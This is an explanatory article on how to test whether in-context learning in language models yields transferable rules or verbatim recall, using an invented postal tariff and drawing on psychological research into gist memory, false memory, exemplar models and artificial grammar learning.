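# Testing whether in-context learning produces transferable skill or verbatim recall

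## What the question is and what would count as an answer

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts how it continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training on a very large collection of text. The weights stop changing after training, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a deployed model's weights, or parameters, as fixed or "frozen". The context, however, changes from one request to the next. It is all the text or other input the model can use when it produces an answer, including instructions, a pasted document, the conversation so far and notes from an earlier session.

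In-context learning is improvement on a task that comes from material in the model's input, with the weights unchanged. For example, a model often answers new inputs better when its context includes a few demonstrations, which are worked examples that pair an input with its correct output. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made the term familiar in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one demonstration (one-shot) and with as many as would fit in its 2,048-token context (few-shot), typically 10 to 100. By the time of GPT-4o the limit had reached 128,000 tokens, according to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), and researchers could try many-shot prompts, which contain hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues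 (2024) found in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* that accuracy on many datasets was still rising at that scale.

A model's score may rise because it has worked out something from the demonstrations that it can use on problems unlike any of them, or because it is looking up stored text. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues said their terms were meant to stay neutral on a related question, whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises a pattern from its training.

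Whether any of this deserves the name "learning" depends on the definition. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) draw the boundary very wide in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*. For them the simplest case is a memory task, in which a model receives a piece of information and has to output it again after a delay. de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, takes a stricter definition from learning theory. A learner sees examples drawn from one distribution P and gets its error on them below some bound ε. It has learnt the task only if the error also stays below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, on a set E drawn from a different distribution Q over the same kind of inputs:

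Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

Here f is the learner, and ε and δ are both smaller than one half. A program that only repeated what it had read would satisfy the first definition but not the second. Most of the disagreement about in-context learning is about cases between the two definitions, which a small example makes easier to understand.

### A postal tariff

Suppose a post office charges 3 per kilogram, plus 2 if the name of the destination city begins with a vowel. The fee is 3w + 2v, where w is the weight in kilograms and v is 1 if the name begins with a vowel and 0 otherwise. The model is given the fees for a 4 kg parcel to Oslo (14) and a 5 kg parcel to Riga (15), but never the formula.

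Those two demonstrations are not enough to identify the tariff. The rule "10 plus the weight" also gives 14 and 15, but it would price a 9 kg parcel to Accra at 19, where the real tariff gives 29. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) points out that data always underdetermine what a learner should do with unseen cases, so what it does with them reveals its own biases. Two more demonstrations, Turin at 2 kg for 6 and Ankara at 7 kg for 23, eliminate "10 plus the weight". Some stranger rules still fit, as some always will, but the real tariff is now the simplest candidate. Experimenters should check that the demonstrations pick out a rule before faulting a model for missing it.

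A model that has these four lines in its context can arrive at a correct fee in four ways.

The model may already know the answer from training. If the post office had published its tariff before the model was trained, the model could know the fees without needing the demonstrations. An invented tariff makes this unlikely, though the model still relies on training to know what a vowel is and how to multiply.

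The model may use verbatim recall, which means reproducing a stored item or answer as it was given. A model that only did this would search the four lines for an exact match and return the fee next to it.

Similarity-based generalisation means answering a new case by weighing the answers to similar stored cases. The simplest version, a nearest-case learner, finds the stored parcel most like the new one in weight and city name, and gives that parcel's fee.

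Finally there is rule abstraction: extracting a relation from many cases and applying it to cases that resemble none of them. The rule learner has arrived at 3w + 2v and no longer needs the list. (Psychologists draw a related line in human memory between verbatim traces and gist, the memory for the meaning or pattern of an experience without its exact surface form.)

| Parcel | Correct fee | Copier | Nearest-case learner | Rule learner |
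|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo, 4 kg (in the list) | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Utrecht, 4 kg (new, close to Oslo) | 14 | no match | 14 | 14 |
| Accra, 9 kg (new, heavier than any in the list) | 29 | no match | 23 | 29 |
| Accra, 9,000 grams | 29 | no match | 23 | 29 |

All three learners give the correct fee for the repeated parcel. Testing more repeated parcels cannot distinguish them, because all three predict the same fee for every item in the list. So a perfect score on familiar cases is no evidence for any one of them over the others.

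Utrecht shows that novelty alone is not enough either. The copier fails on this new parcel, but the nearest-case learner uses Oslo's fee, which happens to be right. This becomes a serious problem with a many-shot prompt, since almost any ordinary parcel has a close match among a thousand demonstrations. Accra at 9 kg does separate the two remaining learners. The nearest-case learner answers 23, the fee for the nearest stored parcel, Ankara at 7 kg. A learner that averaged several stored fees could not do better, because no average of the four can exceed the highest of them.

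The question in grams tests whether the learner's rule applies to the parcel's weight or only to the number given. A learner that had picked up "multiply the number by 3, and add 2 for a vowel" would get Accra right in kilograms but answer 27,002 for the same parcel in grams. Lampinen and colleagues treat the flexible application of what a model has learnt as a separate dimension of generalisation, and give the example of a function learnt on whole numbers and then applied to fractions. Oslo at 4,000 grams would be a poor test, because the learner could recall the stored 14 from the city's name alone.

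### Observations for and against each way of answering

The first step is to measure what the model can do without demonstrations. A no-context control does this by giving the same test without the material to be learned. Correct fees in the control are evidence of prior knowledge. So are answers that stay the same when the demonstrations change. For example, if the tester raises the rate to 4 per kilogram in every demonstration and the model still prices Accra at 29, it was not using the demonstrations, whereas a new price of 38 would show that it was.

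Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning in *Illusion or Algorithm?*. They count an answer as memorised even if the training data contained only text with similar word statistics rather than the exact passage, which makes prior knowledge harder to rule out. Some of their tasks therefore use sequences of random tokens, which no training text is likely to contain. In another task, the model must suppose that two countries have swapped capitals and, given the new capital of one, name the new capital of the other. The correct answer does not appear in the prompt and contradicts the training data.

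Even a gain over the control may not be a gain in skill, because demonstrations also show the model what form the answer should take. A model asked for a fee with no demonstrations might reply that prices vary by carrier, which a scoring program would mark wrong. Four demonstrations show it that the answer is a bare number. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, using five demonstrations per prompt and four models of the GPT-3.5 generation. They split the improvement into three parts: answers that moved into the permitted set of labels, answers that took on a format the scoring program could read, and answers that changed from a wrong label to a right one. The first two accounted for a large part of the improvement. The third was small and unstable, and on some datasets negative. Detailed instructions about the permitted labels, without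 any demonstrations, did about as well. The models are old, but the control should still state the form of the answer, so that any remaining gain has to come from the content of the demonstrations.

If a model succeeds on repeated parcels but fails on altered ones, that is evidence of verbatim recall, especially if its wrong answers are fees copied whole from the list. A correct fee that appears nowhere in the context, such as the 29 for Accra, is strong evidence against verbatim recall.

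Similarity-based generalisation produces a different pattern, in which accuracy falls as the test parcel becomes less like the stored ones, and errors lean towards the fees of the most similar stored parcels. Long and colleagues saw something similar when they chose demonstrations that resembled the test item. The models' answers tended to follow the labels of those demonstrations. When every demonstration came from a wrong category, choosing similar ones did more harm than choosing at random.

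A more direct test is to remove the examples closest to the test items. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Case-Based or Rule-Based* with models they trained on arithmetic. Their result concerns learning through changes to the weights, not learning in context, but the design applies to both. One task was adding two numbers from 0 to 99, which gives about 10,000 possible sums. When the sums were divided randomly into training and test items, the models scored 100%. The researchers then held back a square block of 441 neighbouring sums and trained on the rest, over 95% of the total. Accuracy dropped sharply inside the block, leaving what they call holes, which showed that the models had relied on nearby cases to get the perfect score. In their terms, a model reasons from rules if removing such cases makes no difference, provided the remaining cases are enough to learn the rule.

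For the postal tariff, the equivalent is to remove all demonstrations near 9 kg and ask about Accra again. The removed weights should be at the edge of the range. Otherwise, a learner could average the prices of a 7 kg parcel (23) and an 11 kg parcel (35) to get 29 without having learned the tariff.

Another design leaves one combination of features out of the context. Suppose the context labels a green square and a green circle "dax" and a purple circle "fep", and the model must then label a purple square. Colour alone explains the labels, so a rule learner answers "fep". A learner that goes by overall resemblance favours neither label, because the purple square shares one feature with the green square and one with the purple circle. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) found an even split between the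 two labels in small models they trained from scratch on artificial data. A language model with 70 billion weights leaned towards the rule, while one with a billion went almost entirely by resemblance. A result from one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for another of a different size or training.

The strongest evidence for rule abstraction is a model that prices distant parcels correctly, even after the neighbouring examples are removed and when weights are given in grams. A model's output of the tariff formula is weaker evidence, since the model may not apply it. Uneven performance on inputs that the rule treats alike is evidence against rule abstraction. For example, a tariff of 3w + 2v doesn't depend on the city, so a model that applies it should be equally accurate for cities with common and rare names. Niu and colleagues found similar unevenness in Pythia, a family of openly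 available models. The models could continue patterns of random tokens, so they were not reciting their training data, but they did worse when the tokens were rare.

De Wynter's experiments also address this point, using nine tasks on artificial data, such as deciding whether a string of digits has an even number of zeros. The test sets differed from the demonstrations by increasing amounts. Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 demonstrations. It fell as the test sets became less like the demonstrations, and fell most when the prompt had the model write out its reasoning in steps. The four models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5, all much less capable than the models of late 2026. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and expected them to score higher but remain brittle in the same way.

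Results like these rarely put a model wholly in one class. Dasgupta and colleagues describe a continuum from rules, where a learner relies on fewer features of each case, to stored cases, where it relies on more. Even a pure rule learner has to memorise some things, such as the list of vowels and the multiplication table, and Hu and colleagues note that column addition needs the sums of single digits. They draw the line at whether the set of memorised pieces is finite and small enough for a reasonable set of examples to cover, which is true of the five vowels but not of a separate fee for every possible parcel.

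### How long the gain lasts

A skill should also be durable, which can mean three things here, depending on what the tester does to the context before asking about Accra.

In the mildest grade, the gain survives intervening text. The four demonstrations stay in place, and fifty pages of unrelated material separate them from the question. The copier may pass this test on Oslo as easily as the rule learner does on Accra, so the test measures access to the material and provides little evidence of abstraction.

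The second grade requires the gain to persist when a summary replaces the original examples. The model writes itself a note, the tester deletes the four parcels, and a fresh session receives only the note and the question. This bears on abstraction because a model that only copies can shorten its list of examples only by dropping some, whereas the rule "3 per kilogram, 2 more for a vowel" gives the price of every parcel. If a person writes the note instead, a correct answer of 29 shows that the model can follow a tariff but leaves open whether it could have found one.

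The strictest grade requires the gain to persist after everything supplied is removed, including examples, summaries and files. In-context learning fails this test by definition because it doesn't change the model's weights. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, write this as θₜ = θ₀, meaning that the weights stay the same after any number of sessions. They compare such a system to a person who has written a lesson in a diary and has it only when they consult the diary.

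Xu and colleagues concede, however, that a frozen model may well infer an abstract rule from its context and apply it. For them, the only difference is persistence. Failure at the third grade is therefore not evidence that the model was merely looking up answers. Success wouldn't prove abstraction either, because a developer could train the weights on the four parcels until the model recited them, and it would still recite them with an empty context. If a model with frozen weights prices Accra correctly after the tester has tried to remove everything, it probably either knew the tariff beforehand or had access to a file the tester missed.

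## Human memory for meaning and for exact wording

Psychologists have faced a similar problem with people. Someone who correctly answers a question about a story may remember its words or only its meaning, and the answer alone doesn't show which. One solution is to show people words and sentences they have never seen and record which ones they claim to recognise.

Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists C. J. Brainerd and V. F. Reyna, explains such mistakes by supposing that people store two records of an experience in parallel. A verbatim trace holds surface details, such as a word's spelling and font and the setting in which it appeared. A gist trace holds the experience's meaning and its relations to other things. People retrieve these traces separately, and the two can lead to opposite answers. *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model* (Liu and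 Brainerd, 2026) gives the example of a person who has read the words "pine", "oak" and "willow" and must say whether "maple" was among them. If the person retrieves verbatim traces of the three words, they answer no. If they remember only that the words named trees, "maple" seems familiar and they may answer yes.

Verbatim traces also become inaccessible sooner, so people should rely more on gist as time passes. Gist memory matures more slowly than verbatim memory and keeps improving for longer, so children should sometimes make fewer mistakes like "maple" than adults. According to Liu and Brainerd, researchers have reported many examples of this.

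### Recognising what was never there

In 1967 the psychologist J. S. Sachs published an experiment on how long people remember the wording of a sentence. Ninety-six people listened to 24 recorded passages. After each one they heard a test sentence and said whether it was identical to a sentence in the passage or changed. Some changes altered the meaning, while others kept the meaning and altered only the form, for example by switching between active and passive voice. When the test came immediately after the original sentence, people did well on every type. After another 80 to 160 syllables of the passage, less than a minute of speech, they were still good at noticing changes of meaning but close to chance on changes of form. Sachs concluded that people keep the exact form of a sentence only as long as they need it to work out the meaning.

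Bransford and Franks asked in 1971 whether people also combine the meanings of separate sentences. *The effects of complexity on confidence ratings in linguistic integration* (James, Hillinger and Murphy, 1977) describes their method, which starts from a sentence containing four simple ideas, such as one about ants in the kitchen eating the sweet jelly on the table. People hear some of these ideas alone ("The jelly was sweet") and some in combinations, mixed with sentences from other sets. Later they judge sentences as old or new and rate their confidence. Bransford and Franks found that confidence in having heard a sentence rose sharply with the number of ideas in it, with very similar curves for old and new sentences. They concluded that people had built up the complete idea and kept no trace of the individual sentences.

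James and colleagues showed that this claim was too strong. In one experiment, they warned 16 students that a test was coming and urged them to memorise every sentence word for word. Among sentences with a single idea, the students called 55% of the old ones "old" and 30% of the new ones. For sentences with all four ideas, the figures were 75% and 72%. The students therefore had some exact memory of the shortest sentences, but could hardly tell whether they had heard the longest ones. Another group of participants did reject new sentences that mixed ideas from unrelated sets, giving them an average rating of −4.4 on a scale where −5 meant high confidence that a sentence was new.

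They also pointed out that the method must produce a smaller effect when people remember exact wording better. People are biased towards calling complex sentences old, but they need that bias only when they can't remember whether they saw a sentence.

Much of the later research uses word lists. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, revived a procedure that Deese had published in 1959, now called the Deese-Roediger-McDermott, or DRM, task. Each list consists of words that people associate with a target word, but leaves out the target, known as the critical lure. The list for "sleep" begins with bed, rest, awake, tired and dream. In the first experiment, 36 students heard six lists of 12 words. After each list, they wrote down the words they remembered, having been told not to guess. They recalled 65% of the words they had heard, and falsely recalled the lure after 40%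 of the lists. In a later recognition test, they judged that they had heard 86% of the studied words, 84% of the lures, 21% of weakly related new words and 2% of unrelated ones.

In a second experiment, 30 students heard lists of 15 words. They falsely recalled the lure after 55% of the lists, but recalled only 47% of the words from the middle of the list. They later recognised 81% of the lures from lists they had tried to recall, and 72% from lists after which they had done arithmetic instead. To check whether people tend to accept these words anyway, Roediger and McDermott included lures from lists the students had never heard, and the students accepted 16% of those.

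Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, tested 36 lists designed to make people falsely remember a missing word, and found large differences in how often the lists did so. Deese had already found a good way to predict this. How often the missing word turned up in recall correlated at 0.87 with how often people gave it as an association to the words on its list. His list for "butterfly" never produced a false recall.

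That correlation fits a rival explanation, the activation/monitoring account, which involves no gist trace. In this account, hearing "nurse" and "hospital" also activates the associated word "doctor", and people who don't check where the activation came from may mistake it for a memory of hearing the word. Mak, O'Hagan and colleagues (2023), in *A registered report testing the effect of sleep on Deese-Roediger-McDermott false memory*, judge that both theories can explain nearly all the findings from word lists. Their experiment with 488 people didn't decide between the two. After 12 hours, people who had slept recalled more lures than people who had stayed awake, once the analysis allowed for their other errors, but they also recalled more of the real words. Falsely recalling the word "sleep" therefore shows that people remember more than the list contained, but not that they extracted a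 theme, because word-by-word association could produce the same result.

### Conjoint recognition

In an ordinary recognition test, a yes to "oak" might come from a verbatim trace, a gist trace or a guess. Brainerd, Reyna and Mojardin introduced conjoint recognition in 1999 to estimate how much each contributes. The test uses three kinds of word, or probe. After a list of trees, they might be "oak" (studied), "maple" (new but related) and "spoon" (new and unrelated). Each person receives one of three instructions:

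- V, for verbatim: accept only studied words.
- G, for gist: accept only new words that are related to the studied ones.
- VG: accept both of these.

A person who clearly remembers reading "oak" will accept it under V and VG but reject it under G. A person who remembers the words they read, and so knows that "maple" is new, will accept it under G and VG but reject it under V. In the model, a person who finds only the probe's meaning familiar accepts it under all three instructions. These different acceptance patterns make it possible to separate the processes.

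The model has six memory probabilities. For a studied word, I is the chance of retrieving that word's own verbatim trace. If this fails, E is the chance of retrieving the trace of another studied word instead and wrongly deciding that the probe is new. If both fail, Sₜ is the chance that the meaning feels familiar. For a related word, R is the chance of "recollection rejection", in which a verbatim trace of a studied word reveals that the probe is new. If that fails, P is the chance of "phantom recollection", where the gist is so strong that the person seems to remember seeing the word. Sᵣ is the chance of mere familiarity if neither happens. Finally, b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the chances of guessing yes under V, G and VG. The probability that a person accepts each probe is then:

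| Instruction | Studied word | Related word | Unrelated word |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | I + (1 − I)(1 − E)[Sₜ + (1 − Sₜ)b₁] | (1 − R)P + (1 − R)(1 − P)[Sᵣ + (1 − Sᵣ)b₁] | b₁ |
| G | (1 − I)E + (1 − I)(1 − E)[Sₜ + (1 − Sₜ)b₂] | R + (1 − R)(1 − P)[Sᵣ + (1 − Sᵣ)b₂] | b₂ |
| VG | I + (1 − I)E + (1 − I)(1 − E)[Sₜ + (1 − Sₜ)b₃] | R + (1 − R)P + (1 − R)(1 − P)[Sᵣ + (1 − Sᵣ)b₃] | b₃ |

The terms in square brackets cover cases where no vivid memory, real or illusory, comes to mind, so the person relies on familiarity or, failing that, guesses. There are nine observed rates and nine unknowns. Researchers usually assume that b₂ and b₃ are equal, which leaves one spare observation for checking how well the model fits.

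As an example, take these invented acceptance rates:

| Instruction | Studied word | Related word | Unrelated word |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| G | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| VG | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.10 |

People accept unrelated words 10% of the time under all three instructions, so each guessing rate is 0.10 and the bracketed part is the same in every row. For related words, subtracting V from VG therefore leaves R, which is 0.73 − 0.48 = 0.25. Subtracting G from VG leaves (1 − R)P, which is 0.15, so P is 0.15 ÷ 0.75 = 0.20. Subtracting that 0.15 from the V rate leaves 0.33 for familiarity and guessing. Dividing 0.33 by (1 − R)(1 − P), or 0.60, gives 0.55 for the bracketed part, and solving Sᵣ + (1 − Sᵣ) × 0.10 = 0.55 gives Sᵣ = 0.50. The same steps for studied words, where VG minus G equals I, give I = 0.50, E = 0.20 and Sₜ = 0.50.

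An ordinary test would have produced only the V row, in which people accepted 72% of studied words and 48% of related words. The extra instructions show that people remembered half of the studied words exactly, and that a quarter of the time they knew a related word was new because they remembered a studied one.

### A shorter version of the test

The original design needs a separate group of people for each instruction. Stahl and Klauer simplified it by having everyone label each probe "old", "similar" or "new". Their model has a verbatim and a gist probability for studied words (Vₜ and Gₜ) and for related words (Vᵣ and Gᵣ). When a person retrieves nothing, b is the chance of guessing that the word is either old or similar. Without a verbatim trace to settle the matter, a is the chance of choosing "old" over "similar". For a related word:

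P("old") = (1 − Vᵣ)[Gᵣ + (1 − Gᵣ)b]a

P("similar") = Vᵣ + (1 − Vᵣ)[Gᵣ + (1 − Gᵣ)b](1 − a)

P("new") = (1 − Vᵣ)(1 − Gᵣ)(1 − b)

The equations for a studied word use Vₜ and Gₜ, and verbatim retrieval leads to the response "old" instead of "similar". For an unrelated word, both memory probabilities are zero. This version takes fewer resources to run, but it has six unknowns and only six independent observations, so it can't include a parameter for phantom recollection, and there is no way to check the fit without a further assumption.

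Liu and Brainerd tested whether the shorter version measures what it should. They collected 26 articles with 176 experimental conditions and refitted the raw data with a single set of equations. Across conditions, the two gist measures were correlated with each other (0.71) and almost unrelated to Vₜ. The measures also changed with the conditions as they should. The average Gᵣ was 0.67 when the study material had a strong common theme and 0.22 when the theme was weak, while Vₜ barely differed (0.65 and 0.64). Vₜ fell from 0.46 on a test a few minutes after study to 0.28 on one at least 12 hours later, while Gₜ fell only from 0.39 to 0.32, although these averages come from just two conditions each.

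The shorter test's weak point is its estimate of Vᵣ, the chance of rejecting "maple" because one remembers "oak". The estimates averaged only 0.10, and 44% were exactly zero. In the full version, the corresponding measure was zero in 52 of 609 conditions, about 9%. Liu and Brainerd accept the shorter test as a valid measure of the other three memory processes but leave open whether it validly measures Vᵣ. The full version is therefore the better choice for testing whether a learner uses exact memory to reject near misses.

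It is also uncertain how much of what the equations call gist is meaning. Nieznański, Ford and Obidziński (2023), in *Representation of shared surface information and false memory*, used distorted copies of prototype shapes, which were abstract and chosen because they didn't look like any animal or object. Gist, as the equations measure it, still contributed to false recognition of the unseen prototypes. Their experiments with the full and the shorter version also led to partly different conclusions. In a test on a language model, related probes should therefore share the meaning of the studied items but as little of their wording as possible.

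### Giving the tests to a language model

A system that could only search for exact matches would not accept "sleep" more often than "spoon". If a model does so after reading the list, that is evidence of something beyond verbatim recall, but not yet of rule abstraction. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) describes a word-list test on an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. A word counted as recognised if its numbers were close enough to those of the studied words. With the threshold strict enough to exclude every unrelated word, the system still accepted 58.3% of the lures, about the rate at which people falsely recall them. Similarity alone was enough to produce the effect, which is also how exemplar models of human learning explain it.

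A probe based on the postal tariff could distinguish the two. The tester asks whether the list included a 6 kg parcel to Lima for 18, or one for 15, when it included neither. The fee of 18 follows the tariff, while 15 breaks it but makes the entry more like the stored one for Riga (5 kg for 15). A system that relies on resemblance should be more inclined to accept 15, and one that has extracted the tariff should favour 18.

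Language models don't necessarily make the same mistake as people. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reports a word-list test on models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The first message gave the model 12 lists, and each of the next 168 messages was a question about whether a particular word had been on them. People wrongly say they saw the critical words, which aren't on the lists, about 70% of the time. The larger models did not show this pattern of false reports.

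Those models may still have grasped what the lists were about, because the lists were in the context and a model could look each word up. In Sachs's experiment, people's memory for the wording faded after 80 syllables of further speech, while their memory for the meaning remained. Adding text to a model's context may make the original harder to find, but it leaves the wording intact. In the equations of conjoint recognition, if verbatim retrieval always succeeds, I and R both equal 1, so every term with Sₜ or Sᵣ in it is multiplied by zero and no amount of data can reveal how strong the gist is. This is an extreme case of the point James and colleagues make about people.

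Experimenters therefore have to simulate forgetting by removing or altering the text. They can replace the list with the model's own note, as with the four parcels, and then present the probes. If the note reads "words to do with bedtime", the model would probably accept both "sleep" and "pillow". This is cruder than human forgetting, because the wording disappears all at once and the note determines what survives, but it resembles what happens in agents whose memory systems discard the raw record.

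Altering the text is closer to what Sachs did, and those test sentences are easy to adapt for a model. A tester can present one statement from the context unchanged, one reworded and one with a different meaning, and ask which are exact copies. The instruction has to say explicitly that the question is about wording, since a model that accepts a faithful paraphrase may have thought it was about content. The tester can also reword the demonstrations. If the model's answers get worse when only the phrasing changes, they depended on the phrasing.

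Jiang and Ferraro (2024), in *Beyond Math*, used altered questions to study text that models had memorised in training, rather than text in the context. They gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 questions about characters from well-known television shows, films and novels, and then replaced the characters' names. Accuracy fell by up to about 45%. People's accuracy stayed within 2.2 percentage points of its original level, so the questions themselves had not become harder. Some of the loss may not reflect verbatim recall, because a famous name also gives a model access to general knowledge about the character, which is closer to gist. The models are also well behind those of late 2026, so the study's design will stay useful longer than the 45% figure.

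Published word lists carry another risk, because a model may well have seen them in training. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments on GPT-4.1 that use 12 lists, with words and word order that follow Roediger and McDermott, whose 1995 article prints those lists together with their lures. Exposure to that article in training could lead the model either to produce the lure "sleep" or to reject it. New lists would avoid this problem, and a control with the probes but no list would show how readily the model accepts each lure anyway. Each probe should also have its own conversation, because asking about "sleep" puts the word in the context even if it was not on the list.

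## How people generalise from rules and from stored cases

Fuzzy-trace theory describes two kinds of memory. In a separate and older debate, psychologists have argued over how people handle a new case. Some think practice leaves a person with rules, while others think people store the cases themselves and compare new ones with them. If people do much of their skilled work by comparison, then a language model's use of stored examples doesn't by itself show that it lacks skill.

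### Classifying by resemblance

Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, from 1986, is a theory of classification that contains no rules. Pothos and Wills (2012), in *The generalized context model*, illustrate it with birds: people store individual birds in memory, and classify a new animal by its similarity to the stored examples, or exemplars. In the model's simplest form, the probability of putting item i in category A is its summed similarity to the stored members of A, divided by its summed similarity to everything stored:

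P(A | i) = Σ sᵢⱼ (over every j in A) ÷ Σ sᵢₖ (over every stored k)

Similarity shrinks exponentially with distance, and distance is a weighted sum of the differences on each feature m:

sᵢⱼ = exp(−c dᵢⱼ), where dᵢⱼ = Σ wₘ |xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ|

Here xᵢₘ is the value of item i on feature m, and c sets how steeply similarity falls. The weights wₘ add up to 1 and represent how much attention a person gives each feature.

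Those weights can change which label is more likely. In the earlier example, the green square and green circle are labelled "dax", the purple circle is labelled "fep", and the purple square needs a label. If c is 3.22 and attention is split equally between colour and shape, a difference on one feature reduces similarity to 0.2, and a difference on both reduces it to 0.04. The purple square then has a similarity of 0.2 to the green square, 0.04 to the green circle and 0.2 to the purple circle, so the probability of "fep" is 0.2 ÷ 0.44, or 0.45. If all the attention is on colour, differences in shape no longer count, so the similarity to the purple circle rises to 1 and the other two are both 0.04. The probability of "fep" becomes 1 ÷ 1.08, or 0.93.

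So a model with no rules gives the rule learner's answer nine times out of ten. Nosofsky and Johansen used shifts of attention like this one, together with changes in sensitivity, to reinterpret a wide variety of results that other researchers had attributed to rules or to prototypes (average members of a category). This weakens the purple-square test as evidence about language models. When Chan and colleagues' largest model favoured "fep", it had picked out the relevant feature, but it could still have been comparing cases.

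However, attention can't produce an answer that is missing from the store. In the postal tariff, no choice of weights gives 29 for Accra.

### Practised skill as retrieval

Everybody learns a procedure for arithmetic, but Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, points out that children who start by counting later remember the answers. In Logan's theory, a novice has a general algorithm that is slow but works. Each time the novice meets a problem, memory stores a separate record of the problem and its solution, called an instance. When the problem comes up again, the algorithm and the retrieval of every stored instance start at the same time, and the person answers with whichever finishes first. Performance is automatic when the answer comes from memory.

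The race explains why people speed up with practice, and why the gains get smaller. The time for a task usually follows a power function of the number of practice trials N:

RT = a + bN⁻ᶜ

In this equation, a is the fastest possible time, b is how much practice can reduce the time, and c (a different c from Nosofsky's) is the rate of learning. In Logan's account, practice adds more instances to the race, so the fastest retrieval tends to be faster even though retrieving any single instance takes as long as before. Suppose retrieval times for one instance follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 800 milliseconds. The fastest of two then takes 400 milliseconds on average, and the fastest of four takes 200. The standard deviation falls in the same way. Logan proved that for a broad class of distributions the mean and the standard deviation should fall with the same exponent, which no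 rival theory had predicted. He found that they did in four experiments.

One experiment used alphabet arithmetic, where people judge equations such as A + 2 = C. Beginners count through the letters and take 400 to 500 milliseconds longer for each extra step. The participants practised 80 equations, all from one half of the alphabet, 72 times each over 12 sessions. By then, the size of the number added made almost no difference to their speed. In a thirteenth session, they judged equations from the other half of the alphabet, and each extra step again added about 400 milliseconds. They had memorised the 80 answers rather than learned to count faster.

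The fit was poor only for the "+ 5" problems, where learning sped up abruptly after about 24 presentations because several people had set out to memorise the hardest ones. Logan, as a pilot subject, remembered A + 5 = F by thinking of the psychologist A. F. Sanders. No theory of the time could easily explain this jump.

Another experiment found that people can remember items without benefiting fully from those memories. People who alternated between judging whether a string of letters was a word and whether it was pronounceable gained less speed from repetition than people who only judged whether it was a word. Yet they were just as good at estimating how often they had seen each string. The equivalent in a language model would be quoting stored examples accurately but getting little help from them.

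Logan's theory is narrower than Nosofsky's, because a stored instance helps only when the same problem returns. Logan acknowledged that the theory would need changing to handle similarity, and that people probably learn in more than one way. Even in these experiments, responses to new items got somewhat faster with practice. Later researchers extended the idea to reading and typing, and *Motor control for instance* describes a version for movements as basic as positioning the feet.

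### Strings from an invented grammar

Experiments with artificial grammars seemed to provide the strongest evidence that people store rules. People memorise strings of letters, such as MSSVS or VXRRM, that are generated by following paths through a diagram. They learn only afterwards that the strings followed rules, and then sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical. They do better than chance, but usually can't explain how.

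In a 1969 study, Arthur Reber, who introduced the task, changed the letters but kept the grammar. People found strings in the new letters easier to memorise if the strings followed the old grammar. Reber concluded that they had learned an abstract structure, separate from any particular symbols. In later studies, people classified strings in new letters and typically scored 55% to 60%, where guessing gives 50%.

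Lee Brooks and John Vokey proposed another explanation, which they called abstract analogy. A person who remembers MTVVVM can recognise BDCCCB as the same pattern without having worked out any grammar beforehand. Ordinary test strings can't separate the two explanations, because strings that follow the grammar also tend to look more like the studied ones. Their 1991 experiment therefore varied grammaticality and similarity independently. Half of the test strings were grammatical and half were not, and within each half some strings differed from a studied string by a single letter while others differed by more. Participants accepted more of the similar strings and more of the grammatical ones, and the two effects added together. Overall, participants classified 60% of strings correctly in the original letters and 56% in new ones.

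This crossed design suits any learner, because the experimenter doesn't have to assume in advance that the learner uses only one method. For the postal tariff, the design uses the same four parcels in the context (Oslo, 4 kg, for 14; Riga, 5 kg, for 15; Turin, 2 kg, for 6; Ankara, 7 kg, for 23). The question is whether each entry follows the post office's pricing.

| Entry | Follows the tariff | Matches a listed parcel except for the city | Rule learner | Learner by resemblance |
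|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utrecht, 4 kg, 14 | yes | yes | accepts | accepts |
| Bergen, 4 kg, 14 | no (should be 12) | yes | rejects | accepts |
| Accra, 9 kg, 29 | yes | no | accepts | rejects |
| Accra, 9 kg, 27 | no (should be 29) | no | rejects | rejects |

Suppose a model is tested on many entries of each kind and accepts 80%, 60%, 50% and 30% of them, going down the table. It accepts 65% of the entries that follow the tariff and 45% of those that don't, so following the rule raises acceptance by 20 percentage points. It accepts 70% of the entries close to a listed parcel and 40% of the others, so resemblance raises acceptance by 30 points. A test using only the entries in the top and bottom rows would have found a gap of 50 points, with no way to tell how much of it was due to the rule and how much to resemblance.

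The design depends on how similarity is measured. In 1994 Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire repeated the comparison with strings in which pairs and triples of letters were equally common in the similar and dissimilar groups. The effect of similarity to whole strings disappeared, so people had apparently been responding to familiar fragments. Shanks, in *Similarity Effects in Artificial Grammar Learning*, reports experiments that vary whole-string similarity and fragment similarity in turn, each independently of the grammar. In the grammar they use, the first letter of a string determines the fifth, the second determines the sixth, and so on, so neighbouring letters don't indicate whether a string is grammatical. Anyone adapting the design to a language model must also choose a measure of similarity, for example by deciding whether "27" and "29" count as close because they differ by one character.

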